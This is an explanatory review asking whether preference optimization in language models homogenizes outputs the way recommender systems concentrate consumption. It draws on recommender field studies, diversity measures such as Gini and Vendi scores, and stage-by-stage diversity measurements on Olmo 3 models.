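# Does preference optimization homogenize model outputs the way recommenders homogenize consumption?

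## How recommenders and language models learn from people's choices

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will choose or like and shows the highest-scoring ones. Online shops and streaming services use recommenders to suggest what to buy or play next. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers turn the model into an assistant partly through preference optimization, which trains it on judgments of which of two answers is better.

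Recommenders and language models both learn from people's choices, and critics have accused both of homogenization, or making what people receive more alike. The dispute over recommenders is older. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, already found two camps, one holding that recommenders help people discover niche products and the other that they make popular products more popular. For language models, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite studies that found less varied output in summaries, reasoning and open-ended writing after this kind of training. Whether both systems homogenize through the same process depends on how each turns choices into output and on how variety is defined.

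### From logged choices to a ranked list

Most large platforms learn from what users do, since few users rate things. Platforms automatically record clicks, purchases and plays, which engineers call implicit feedback. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) points out that this record contains only positive observations. If a shopper never bought a certain kettle, the record doesn't show whether they disliked it or never came across it.

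The system uses the log to compute a score for every pair of user and item. Content-based systems compare an item's attributes, such as its author or genre, with those of items the user liked before. Collaborative filtering does not use attributes and recommends items that users with similar histories chose. Collaborative filtering dominates online retail. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, learned from a website-testing company that only two of several hundred firms with recommenders used a content-based design.

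Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, fit many of these designs into a single formula. The system keeps one list of numbers for the preferences of user *u* and another for the attributes of item *i*, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$s(u,i) = p_u \cdot q_i$$

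In matrix factorization, a common kind of collaborative filtering, training searches for the numbers that best reproduce the log. A bestseller list also fits the formula if every user has the same preference numbers, so that everyone sees the same ranking.

Rendle and colleagues dealt with the missing negatives by comparing items in pairs. Their method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, takes an item *i* that a user chose and an item *j* that the same user did not choose, and assumes that the user prefers *i*. The model gives that preference the probability

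$$P(u \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \sigma\big(s(u,i) - s(u,j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until the logged choices look as probable as possible. The method has lasted: *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) still calls it the standard objective for implicit feedback.

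The recommender then ranks the items for each user and shows the top *k*. On the Canadian retail site that Lee and Hosanagar studied, *k* was six by default. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used lists of twenty in their simulations for *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. Some users pick from the list and others find items on their own, but every pick is logged, and engineers periodically retrain the system on the log. The Canadian retailer started from 60 days of logs and recomputed the similarities between its products every three days. The system's outputs therefore shape the data for its next round of training, which creates a feedback loop.

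### From pretraining to preference optimization

A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learned to predict text, much of it from the web. Its answers reproduce much of the variety of human writing, including the mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers to questions on the subject. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, removes some variety on purpose, and any complaint about lost variety has to allow for that.

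*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a group of assistants, from its model GPT-3. A team of some 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

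Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores produce judgments. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt *x*, answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ and a score *r*,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here *d* is the first answer's lead in score, and σ is the same logistic function as in Bayesian Personalized Ranking.

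Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. If one answer scores a point higher, it has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Fitting the formula means finding the scores that make the judgments most probable.

Training on the score alone could push the language model towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore maximizes the score minus a charge for moving away from the starting point:

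$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, which researchers call the policy, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the SFT model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and it is zero when they agree. The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for differing from π_ref, so a small β means strong optimization. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Loss of diversity was therefore a known risk of the method, and the KL penalty was meant to limit it.

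Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. At the optimum, an answer's reward corresponds to how much the policy has raised or lowered that answer's probability compared with the reference. Rafailov and colleagues put this ratio where the reward stood in the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the language model directly on pairs of a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l. If ρ(*y*) stands for the policy's probability of answer *y* divided by the reference's probability of it, the formula becomes

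$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The steps are largest for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

Recent pipelines use these methods in sequence and rely less on human judges, so people's choices can reach a model partly through other language models. Olmo 3, the open model family that Karouzos and colleagues examined, is trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty. Two other language models wrote the example answers for SFT in its reasoning version, and a language model judged some of the preference pairs for its direct-answer version.

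### What corresponds to what

| Recommender | Language model |
|---|---|
| Item | Answer |
| Catalogue | All possible texts |
| User with a history | Prompt |
| Click or purchase | Judgment that one answer is better |
| Score for a user and an item | Reward for a prompt and an answer |
| Top-*k* list | Answer drawn at random from the policy |
| Retraining on new logs | New comparisons of the updated model's answers |

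The comparison is strongest in the mathematics. Bayesian Personalized Ranking and Bradley-Terry both pass the difference between two scores through a logistic function, and both fit the scores to observed choices. The data differ more. An RLHF labeler has read both answers and rejected one, whereas the losing item in a recommender's pair is one that the user did not choose and may never have been shown. An item can therefore lose just because it is obscure, which cannot happen to an answer within a preference pair. A similar disadvantage does arise earlier, when the pairs are created, because the model being trained usually produces the answers, and labelers rarely get to judge an answer that it almost never writes.

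The score *s*(*u*,*i*) also depends on the user, whereas the reward *r*(*x*,*y*) does not, so a standard reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. In the terms of Chaney and colleagues, this amounts to a separate bestseller list for each prompt. The people who judge the answers are also not the same as the people who receive them, whereas a shop's recommender learns from the customers it serves. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is some evidence that contractors share tastes, but it is little evidence about the public, and Ouyang and colleagues call for work on broader groups of users.

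The analogy between recommenders and language models is perhaps weakest for the catalogue. A shop has a fixed stock, so customers can search for a product that is never recommended to them, whereas users can only get a text if the model writes it. The two systems also use scores differently. A ranked list depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all of them changes nothing. A policy samples its answers at random, and how often each answer comes up depends partly on the size of the gaps between rewards relative to β.

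### Variety for one person and variety for everyone

Individual diversity is the variety in the items or answers that one person receives. Aggregate diversity is the variety across all users combined. Recommender researchers measure both, and one can rise while the other falls.

Language model researchers, by contrast, typically send one prompt to the model many times and compare the answers. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, measured how much they differed, and averaged over prompts. Someone who asks for a bedtime story ordinarily reads only one answer, so the other 15 stand for what 15 other people with the same request would get. Sample diversity therefore resembles a recommender's aggregate diversity among people who want the same thing, not its individual diversity, even though all the samples come from one prompt.

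The match is not exact, because real users word the same request differently, and a programmer who generates many solutions to keep the best one receives all the samples. But the closest counterpart to a shopper's individual diversity would be the variety in everything one person reads from the model over weeks of different questions, which repeated sampling of a fixed prompt does not measure.

### The measures

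The Gini coefficient measures how unequally choices are spread across items. It is the average gap between two items' sales, divided by twice the average sales per item. A value of 0 means that all items sell equally, and a value near 1 means that a few items account for almost all sales. Researchers also compute it for single users, but they differ in which items they include. Barlacchi and colleagues include only the items that a user has consumed at least once, so a listener who plays only one artist scores 0, the same as a listener who plays fifty artists once each. Lee and Hosanagar include every item on the site, even those the user did not consume, which puts their average shopper above 0.99. The two studies' individual figures are therefore not directly comparable.

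Catalogue coverage is the share of the catalogue that reaches at least one user. It is easy to misuse because it grows with the number of users. In Lee and Hosanagar's data, shoppers without recommendations viewed 76,820 of 82,290 products, or 93%, while shoppers who saw recommendations based on purchases viewed 45,611, or 55%. But the group without recommendations was more than six times as large, so the raw gap can't be used to measure the recommender's effect.

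Jaccard overlap is the number of items two users have in common divided by the number that at least one of them has. It runs from 0 to 1. Fleder and Hosanagar explain why similarity between users cannot replace the Gini coefficient as a measure of sales concentration. Users are perfectly alike if they all buy the same single product, and also if they all buy the entire catalogue in equal amounts. Sales are as concentrated as possible in the first case and perfectly even in the second.

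Counting distinct items works poorly for texts, since two long answers rarely match word for word. Researchers instead use a separate neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Mean embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two answers' embeddings, averaged over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when all answers mean the same and close to 1 when they are unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues add two measures. One counts distinct word sequences, corrected for length, to measure variety of wording. The other uses a classifier to test whether the answers imply or contradict one another.

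The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), expresses variety as an effective number of distinct answers. One builds a table of the similarities between all *n* answers, scales it so that its diagonal sums to 1, and takes its eigenvalues λ. These also sum to 1 and behave like shares, so one can compute their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

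*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score runs from 1, when all answers are identical, to *n*, when all are completely dissimilar. If eight of 16 answers tell one story and the other eight tell a completely different one, the score is 2. If 15 tell the first story and one tells the second, the score drops to 1.26, although both stories still occur. Rare answers add little to the score, which is a drawback for anyone interested in the long tail, the many items that few people choose. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants with an adjustable setting that gives rare items more weight.

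A small example shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Four users choose from a catalogue of four items. At first, each user buys one item twice, and no two users buy the same item. Later, influenced by a recommender, all four users buy the same two items, once each. In the last two rows of the table, different items count as completely dissimilar.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
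| Distinct items per user | 1 | 2 |
| Distinct items over all users | 4 | 2 |
| Catalogue coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient of total sales | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average Jaccard overlap between users | 0 | 1 |
| Mean distance between all eight purchases | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Vendi score of all eight purchases | 4 | 2 |

Each user has gained variety, while the group has lost half of its variety. The individual Gini coefficient used by Barlacchi and colleagues would not show the gain, because it is 0 for every user both before and after. The usual test for language models would not show it either. Pooling eight answers to one prompt is like pooling these eight purchases, which would show only the fall from four to two.

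## What recommenders do to the spread of consumption

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than users' tastes warrant. If 30% of viewers would enjoy one film more than any other, a perfect recommender shows it to those 30%, while a biased one also shows it to people who would have preferred something else. This bias can appear in a single round of learning, before any feedback loop starts and without any error in the statistics.

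### How thin data favors popular items

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, describe the process with three titles on a streaming service: a superstar S, a moderately popular "middle-tail" title M and a long-tail title L. User *i* gets from title *j* the enjoyment

$$U_{ij} = \mu_j + \theta_{ij}$$

where μ is the title's general popularity, highest for S and lowest for L, and θ is the user's personal taste for it, which averages zero. In the model the platform can measure μ exactly, but it gets only a noisy signal η of each personal taste. The noise is worst for obscure titles, because a title that few people have watched leaves little evidence about who would like it.

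The recommender therefore discounts each signal according to its precision α, as a careful statistician would, and scores the title as

$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + w_j\,\eta_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\alpha_j \sigma^2}{1+\alpha_j \sigma^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of personal tastes. The signal counts almost fully when the weight *w* is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0. The precision α is the quality of the algorithm multiplied by the amount of data on the title, so a better algorithm or more data raises the weight.

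Suppose S is one point more popular than L, tastes have a standard deviation of 1, and the precision is 10 for S and 0.1 for L. The weights are then 0.91 and 0.09. A viewer whose taste for L is two points above average and whose taste for S is average would enjoy L one point more than S. But even if both signals happen to be exactly right, L scores only 0.18 points above its popularity, so S is still 0.82 points ahead and the system recommends S.

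If one leaves M out, the share of all users for whom L comes first has a simple form:

$$P(s_L > s_S) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_S-\mu_L}{\sigma\sqrt{w_L+w_S}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With perfect information both weights would be 1, and the system would correctly recommend L to 24% of users. With the weights above, it recommends L to 16%. An algorithm one tenth as good would bring this down to 8%, and one ten times better would raise it to 21%.

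The recommender in this example makes the best recommendations it can for each user from the data it has. If it treated weak signals as reliable, it would recommend L to many people who don't like it. Popularity bias can therefore come from sound guesses, which makes it hard to remove without making recommendations worse. Training methods such as Bayesian Personalized Ranking can add to the bias, because they treat items a user never saw as less preferred than items the user chose, and obscure items are rarely seen.

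Selection then widens the gap. A shop with six slots on a page doesn't show the seventh-ranked product, however close its score is to the sixth's. If the same product ranks seventh for thousands of customers, a tiny deficit in score keeps it off all of their pages.

Fleder and Hosanagar studied this effect in a model with two products, white and black. Without a recommendation, each customer buys white with probability *p*. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more among similar customers, and the customer follows the suggestion with probability *r*. The next customer therefore buys white with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* while white leads and *p*(1 − *r*) while it trails. If the first probability is above one half and the second is below it, white's share of sales eventually settles at one of these two values.

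Suppose customers lean slightly towards white (*p* = 0.55) and follow three in four recommendations (*r* = 0.75). White then ends up with either 89% or 14% of sales, depending largely on early luck. Concentration rises for most values of *p* and *r*, but not all. With *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.25, white can end up with 70% or 45% of sales, and the 45% outcome is more even than the 60–40 split that customers would have produced without recommendations.

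The concentration depends on the recommender always suggesting the product that is ahead, even if only slightly. If it instead suggested white with a probability equal to white's share *x* of past sales, the long-run share would satisfy *x* = *p*(1 − *r*) + *rx*, whose only solution is *x* = *p*. The recommender would still learn from its own sales, but white's long-run share would be the same as without it. A language model's random sampling is closer to this proportional rule than to a top-*k* list, which is one reason not to assume that the two kinds of system concentrate in the same way.

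### Compared with no recommendations

Fleder and Hosanagar tested actual algorithms by simulating 50 customers and 50 products as points on a map. Customers prefer nearby products but know only some products, mostly the mainstream ones near the middle of the map. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and briefly makes it more appealing. Without recommendations, the Gini coefficient of sales averaged 0.72, which they had chosen to match estimates for clothing, music and books. A standard collaborative filter raised it to 0.81.

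They also tried a filter that divides each product's score by its total sales, a common way to hold back bestsellers. The Gini coefficient still rose, to 0.74, and it rose in 84% of 1,000 runs. Yet the average customer bought 1.83 different products instead of 1.67, because people discovered products that were new to them but that others were already buying. These effects depend on how persuasive recommendations are. When recommendations only informed customers about a product without persuading them to buy it, the standard filter raised the Gini coefficient by just 1.4%, and the discounting filter lowered it by the same amount.

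Lee and Hosanagar tested the prediction with data from a two-week experiment that the Canadian retailer ran on 1,138,238 users in August 2013. The retailer randomly showed about a tenth of its visitors a panel of products that people who viewed the current item had also viewed, and another tenth a panel of products that people who bought the item had also bought. The rest saw no panel.

Both filters concentrated views and purchases in the aggregate, the purchase-based filter more strongly. Lee and Hosanagar mainly counted sales by narrow subcategory, such as speakers or desktop computers. With purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling subcategory made up 5.6% of sales, against 2.2% in the control group, and the top five made up 14.5%, against 10.0%. When they analyzed each of the shop's 16 departments separately, they found that the purchase-based filter significantly concentrated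 purchases in seven departments when counting by subcategory, and in all 16 when counting by individual product.

The diversity of individual shoppers' purchases did not clearly fall. This was a weak test, since only about 1.5% of visitors bought anything and most of those bought a single item. But purchase patterns suggest that some shoppers explored more. The five best-selling subcategories each shared customers with an average of 52 other subcategories, compared with 36 without recommendations. As in the simulation, people seem to have explored more but ended up buying the same things as each other.

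Lee and Hosanagar also report that niche products gained sales but lost market share, because recommendations increased sales overall and popular products gained most. The loss of share is better supported than the gain in sales. Under the purchase-based filter, subcategories outside the top quarter fell from 18.5% of sales to 16.0%, while purchases per visitor rose by only about 5%, which implies that these subcategories sold about 9% less. The separate test that found a gain may have ranked or counted subcategories differently, so it is uncertain whether niche products actually sold more.

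### Compared with a list of popular items

An empty space is a natural baseline for a recommendation panel on a product page. Lee and Hosanagar considered showing the control group the shop's bestsellers instead, but argued that these would be irrelevant to someone looking at a particular product. On a streaming service's home page, however, a list of popular titles is a realistic baseline. Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated this baseline, and a list of the five bestsellers produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85. Both collaborative filters lowered concentration compared with that list, including the standard one, which had raised it compared with no recommendations.

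*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analyzes a field experiment that Spotify ran in April and May 2019. The 852,937 participants were paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Each had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For the control group, Spotify filled the shelf with the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic information.

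Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. All of the increase came from people who would otherwise not have streamed a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity by the entropy of a listener's streams over 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is zero if all streams fall in one category and grows as they spread out. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalization. That comparison isn't causal by itself, since personalization changed who became a listener. But the estimated effect on people who would have listened with or without personalization was nearly the same, a fall of 11.29%.

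Aggregate diversity, measured as how far each listener's mix of categories lay from the average mix, rose by 5.96%, so listeners became less like one another. Consumption also became more evenly spread, with the Gini coefficient across the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts in each group falling from 0.692 to 0.642. Personalization thus made the group's listening more varied even though each listener heard a narrower range, the reverse of the pattern in which everyone discovers the same new products. Most of these effects faded quickly once the experiment ended.

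Netflix has published a similar comparison, though only as a simulation. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, 2026) fitted a model of viewers' choices to five weeks of data from early 2025, covering about two million American users and 7,000 titles. They used it to compute what people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They measured engagement as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and concentration with the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares. One divided by the HHI gives an effective number of equally popular titles.

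| Replacement for the current system | Engagement | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

The effective number of titles would fall by 30% with the popularity list and by 27% with matrix factorization, which resembles the method Netflix used a decade earlier. Yet the Gini coefficient would hardly change in either case. The effective number is based on the HHI, which squares each title's share and is therefore sensitive to the largest titles. The Gini coefficient compares all pairs of titles, most of which presumably get little viewing under any system. A claim that the older algorithms would greatly reduce diversity therefore applies mainly to the most-watched titles.

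The simulation has some experimental support. In a separate trial, Netflix changed how often certain kinds of titles appeared on users' home pages, and the model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they watched. But those changes were about as large as the ones in Netflix's routine experiments, and replacing the whole recommender is a much bigger change. The version of matrix factorization that Zielnicki and colleagues simulated was also basic and untuned, which may make the current system look better by comparison.

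### Compared with an older algorithm

Aridor and colleagues used an experiment to study the narrower question of what happens when an already good recommender gets better. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on a frozen version of its algorithms and gave another group every update as it came out. The two groups had 8,559,252 members in total. The updates included new model architectures, different weights for plays and ratings, and better use of existing data. None was designed to promote or demote titles by popularity.

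The researchers called the top 5% of titles by plays superstars, the bottom half the long tail, and everything between them the middle tail. Under the updated system, both recommendations and plays moved from superstars to the middle tail, and the long tail barely changed. The HHI of recommendations fell by 5.7%, but that of plays fell by only 1.2%. Some difference is expected, since people also search for titles or continue a series they have started. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles per user by 1.2%.

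These small changes came from two months of routine work, without an obvious loss of quality. Users finished more titles and gave more positive ratings in total, although the share of ratings that were positive fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the extra viewing included titles that people liked a little less and would not otherwise have started.

One explanation follows from the three-title model. The system already matches superstars to their fans, so better algorithms can add little. Signals for long-tail titles remain too weak to overcome the popularity gap, and few users would rank those titles first anyway. Middle-tail titles have enough data for an improved algorithm to use and enough potential viewers for the improvement to matter. Titles of middling popularity also gained the most from targeting in the simulation by Zielnicki and colleagues.

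The experiment supports this account less strongly than it may seem to, because Aridor and colleagues derive their predictions from an explicit assumption that improvements help the middle tail most. The result mainly confirms that this assumption holds for Netflix at present. In the version of the model with noisy signals, the largest gains go to the superstar while the algorithm is poor, then to the middle tail, and finally to the long tail once the algorithm is extremely good. The same kind of improvement could therefore have quite different effects on a younger platform.

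### Where the disagreement comes from

The next table gives every field result as the effect of the recommender in the first column compared with the baseline in the second.

| Recommender | Baseline | Aggregate concentration | Individual diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's collaborative filters, 2013 | No recommendations | Higher | No clear change |
| Spotify's personalized podcasts, 2019 | Podcasts popular in the user's demographic group | Lower (Gini 0.692 to 0.642) | 11.5% lower among listeners |
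| Netflix's updated system, 2025 | Frozen system | Lower (HHI −1.2%) | 1.2% more titles per user |
| Netflix's system, simulated | Popular titles | Lower (HHI −30%) | Not reported |
| Netflix's system, simulated | Matrix factorization | Lower (HHI −27%) | Not reported |
| Netflix's system, simulated | Random titles | Slightly higher (HHI +2.6%) | Not reported |

The aggregate results vary with the baseline. Recommenders appear to concentrate consumption when compared with no recommendations or random ones, and to diversify it when compared with a popularity list or an older algorithm. Holtz and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Lee and Hosanagar to the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity. The measure cannot explain the disagreement about aggregate diversity, because both teams computed Gini coefficients and found effects of opposite sign. The baseline could explain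 it, since changing the baseline in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation reversed the sign for the same algorithm. This remains an inference about the field results, because neither experiment included all three conditions: no recommendations, popular items and personalized items.

The size of the effect seems to depend mostly on the algorithm. In the Netflix simulation, matrix factorization raises the HHI by 41% over random titles, while the current system raises it by less than 3% over the same baseline. If that is roughly right, the concentration at the Canadian retailer may come more from the collaborative filters of that generation than from personalization itself. A retailer that still uses a standard filter could see similar concentration, and the estimate comes from a model of a single platform.

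The findings on individuals are harder to reconcile. Lee and Hosanagar's individual Gini coefficients average above 0.99, which leaves very little room for a difference to show. Holtz and colleagues looked at broad categories, and their result depends on whom they count. If they include everyone in the experiment and give non-listeners an entropy of zero, personalization increases individual diversity by 21%, simply because more people listen to something. The baseline may also matter, since a list of popular podcasts probably covers several genres, while ten podcasts picked for one person's taste are more likely to resemble one another.

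Researchers who study language models also have to choose a baseline. They usually compare an assistant with its own base model or SFT model, which isolates the effect of training. But without the assistant, few people would use a base model. They might search the web or write the text themselves, so an assistant could produce less varied text than its base model without narrowing what people read and write.

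Much of the favorable evidence also comes from the platforms. Four of the Spotify study's six authors worked for the company, and a fifth did the analysis as an intern there. Everyone who worked on the Netflix experiment was a Netflix employee at the time, and five of them also worked on the Netflix simulation, so the two papers are not independent. The authors disclose these ties, and random assignment limits how far interests can bias an experiment's results, but a company can still decide which experiments its staff may publish, and outsiders cannot rerun them. The retail study, by two university researchers using a retailer's data, is the one that found more concentration.

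The studies disagree less about the long tail. Niche products lost market share at the retailer, their share barely changed on Netflix, and the Spotify figures on concentration cover only the 1,000 most popular podcasts in each group. None of these experiments shows a recommender shifting consumption substantially towards the most obscure items. The three-title model suggests that better algorithms alone have not done so because hardly anyone has tried these items, which leaves little evidence about who would like them. To learn more, a platform has to use other information, such as a title's genre and cast, or show the title to people before it has good reason to expect they will like it.

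## How much diversity language models lose, and at which training stage

Developers of some open language models release a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can send the same prompts to every copy and see at which stage the outputs become less varied. The effect of recommenders is harder to isolate. Nobody can observe what the same Netflix viewers would have watched without recommendations, so researchers need a control group or a simulation.

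*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) is an early comparison, now mainly of historical interest. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after SFT, in both wording and embedding distance. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

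Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. This is closer to measuring individual diversity. RLHF reduced this diversity too, but only slightly. Most of the loss was in the variety of answers that different people would get to the same request.

The researchers also raised the KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its SFT starting point, but variety within each post fell further. In models that follow general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, possibly because their measures were designed for short texts. The comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure any variety lost during SFT. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, another early attempt to separate the stages, distinguishes variety in next-word prediction from variety in whole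 answers and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to short stories and questions about contested values. The table gives the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's. Think models reason before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly.

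| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 | None |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | None |
| RL with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 | 93 |

DPO is the only preference optimization method in the table. After SFT, the Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed 4 percentage points, about a tenth of what remained. The Instruct model still had 62% after SFT, and DPO removed 23 points, more than a third of what remained. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little diversity to remove once a model's answers are nearly all alike.

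The Instruct column is easy to misread because the developers made Instruct-SFT by training the finished Think-SFT model, not the base model, on different examples. Diversity therefore fell from 100 to 38 with Think-SFT, rose to 62 with Instruct-SFT, and fell to 39 with DPO. The researchers think diversity recovered because the Instruct examples came from several sources, whereas two closely related models had written the Think examples. But retraining a narrowed model on almost any new data might restore some diversity, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

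The last column is weak evidence about whether preference optimization reduces diversity, because the reward came from automatic checks, such as whether an answer was correct or met a format requirement, rather than from judgments of which of two answers was better. These models also improved much less. They solved 50 to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for Instruct. When a language model compared their stories with the base model's, it chose theirs only about half the time. Checkable rewards can also reduce diversity sharply. On GSM8K, the last stage of the Instruct line alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

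Olmo 3 has no version trained with DPO directly from the base model. Such a model would show most clearly how much diversity preference optimization removes on its own. The available evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, in this family, SFT removed the most diversity and DPO removed a substantial amount where SFT had left some.

The loss of diversity also varied widely between tasks. The Think line lost 78% of its diversity on questions about contested values, where a single perspective is hardest to defend. In story writing both lines lost about 63%, yet the judging model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not restore diversity, and it lowered accuracy by as much as 32% on the hardest math and coding tasks. The loss of diversity therefore seems to come from what the models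 have learned rather than from reasoning before they answer.

### How varied the base model was to begin with

If most of the loss happens during SFT, SFT could either create the narrowness or bring out narrowness already present in the base model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue for the second view. They first confirmed that answers are already very similar after SFT in Olmo 3 and in Tülu 3, another open family, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. DPO and later training made them only modestly more similar.

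They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model a sentence pattern but avoided the five test topics, such as time and doubt, and the images the model might use for them. The model still had a favorite image for four of the five topics. When the researchers added one training metaphor that used the model's favorite image for a topic, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of its answers. When they instead added a metaphor with a food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model never adopted it.

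Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their own data contradict the second claim, because the model learned to use an odd metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Real SFT data contain millions of examples, so a phrase or an opinion could easily recur that often.

The tests on base models, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, are harder to dismiss. The base version of Llama 3.1 gave varied answers when asked only to complete a metaphor about time. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Olmo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers. The effect was weaker for other topics. In metaphors about language, Llama's most common image appeared in only 21% of answers.

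So a base model's variety depends on the prompt. Base models continue all kinds of text, and some of their variety probably comes from uncertainty about which kind a prompt belongs to. A friendly opening removes much of that uncertainty, and so does SFT. The percentages for Olmo 3 also depend on how the researchers prompted the base model. A more assistant-like prompt might have reduced the base model's variety, making the measured loss smaller.

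### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes that post-training is meant to remove. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and computed the average distance between all 16 answers and between only the correct ones. If the correct answers have moved closer together by as much as the whole set has, the removal of errors cannot explain the loss of variety.

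| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Three sets of math problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | Under 10% |

On IFEval, most of the diversity loss was real narrowing, while on MBPP most of it came from dropping programs that did not work. The low HumanEval figure may be misleading because it is based on a general text embedding. When the researchers compared the programs' structure, they found that the Think model's correct solutions were quite uniform.

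Less variety among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but 16 nearly identical solutions also provide almost no independent check on one another. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

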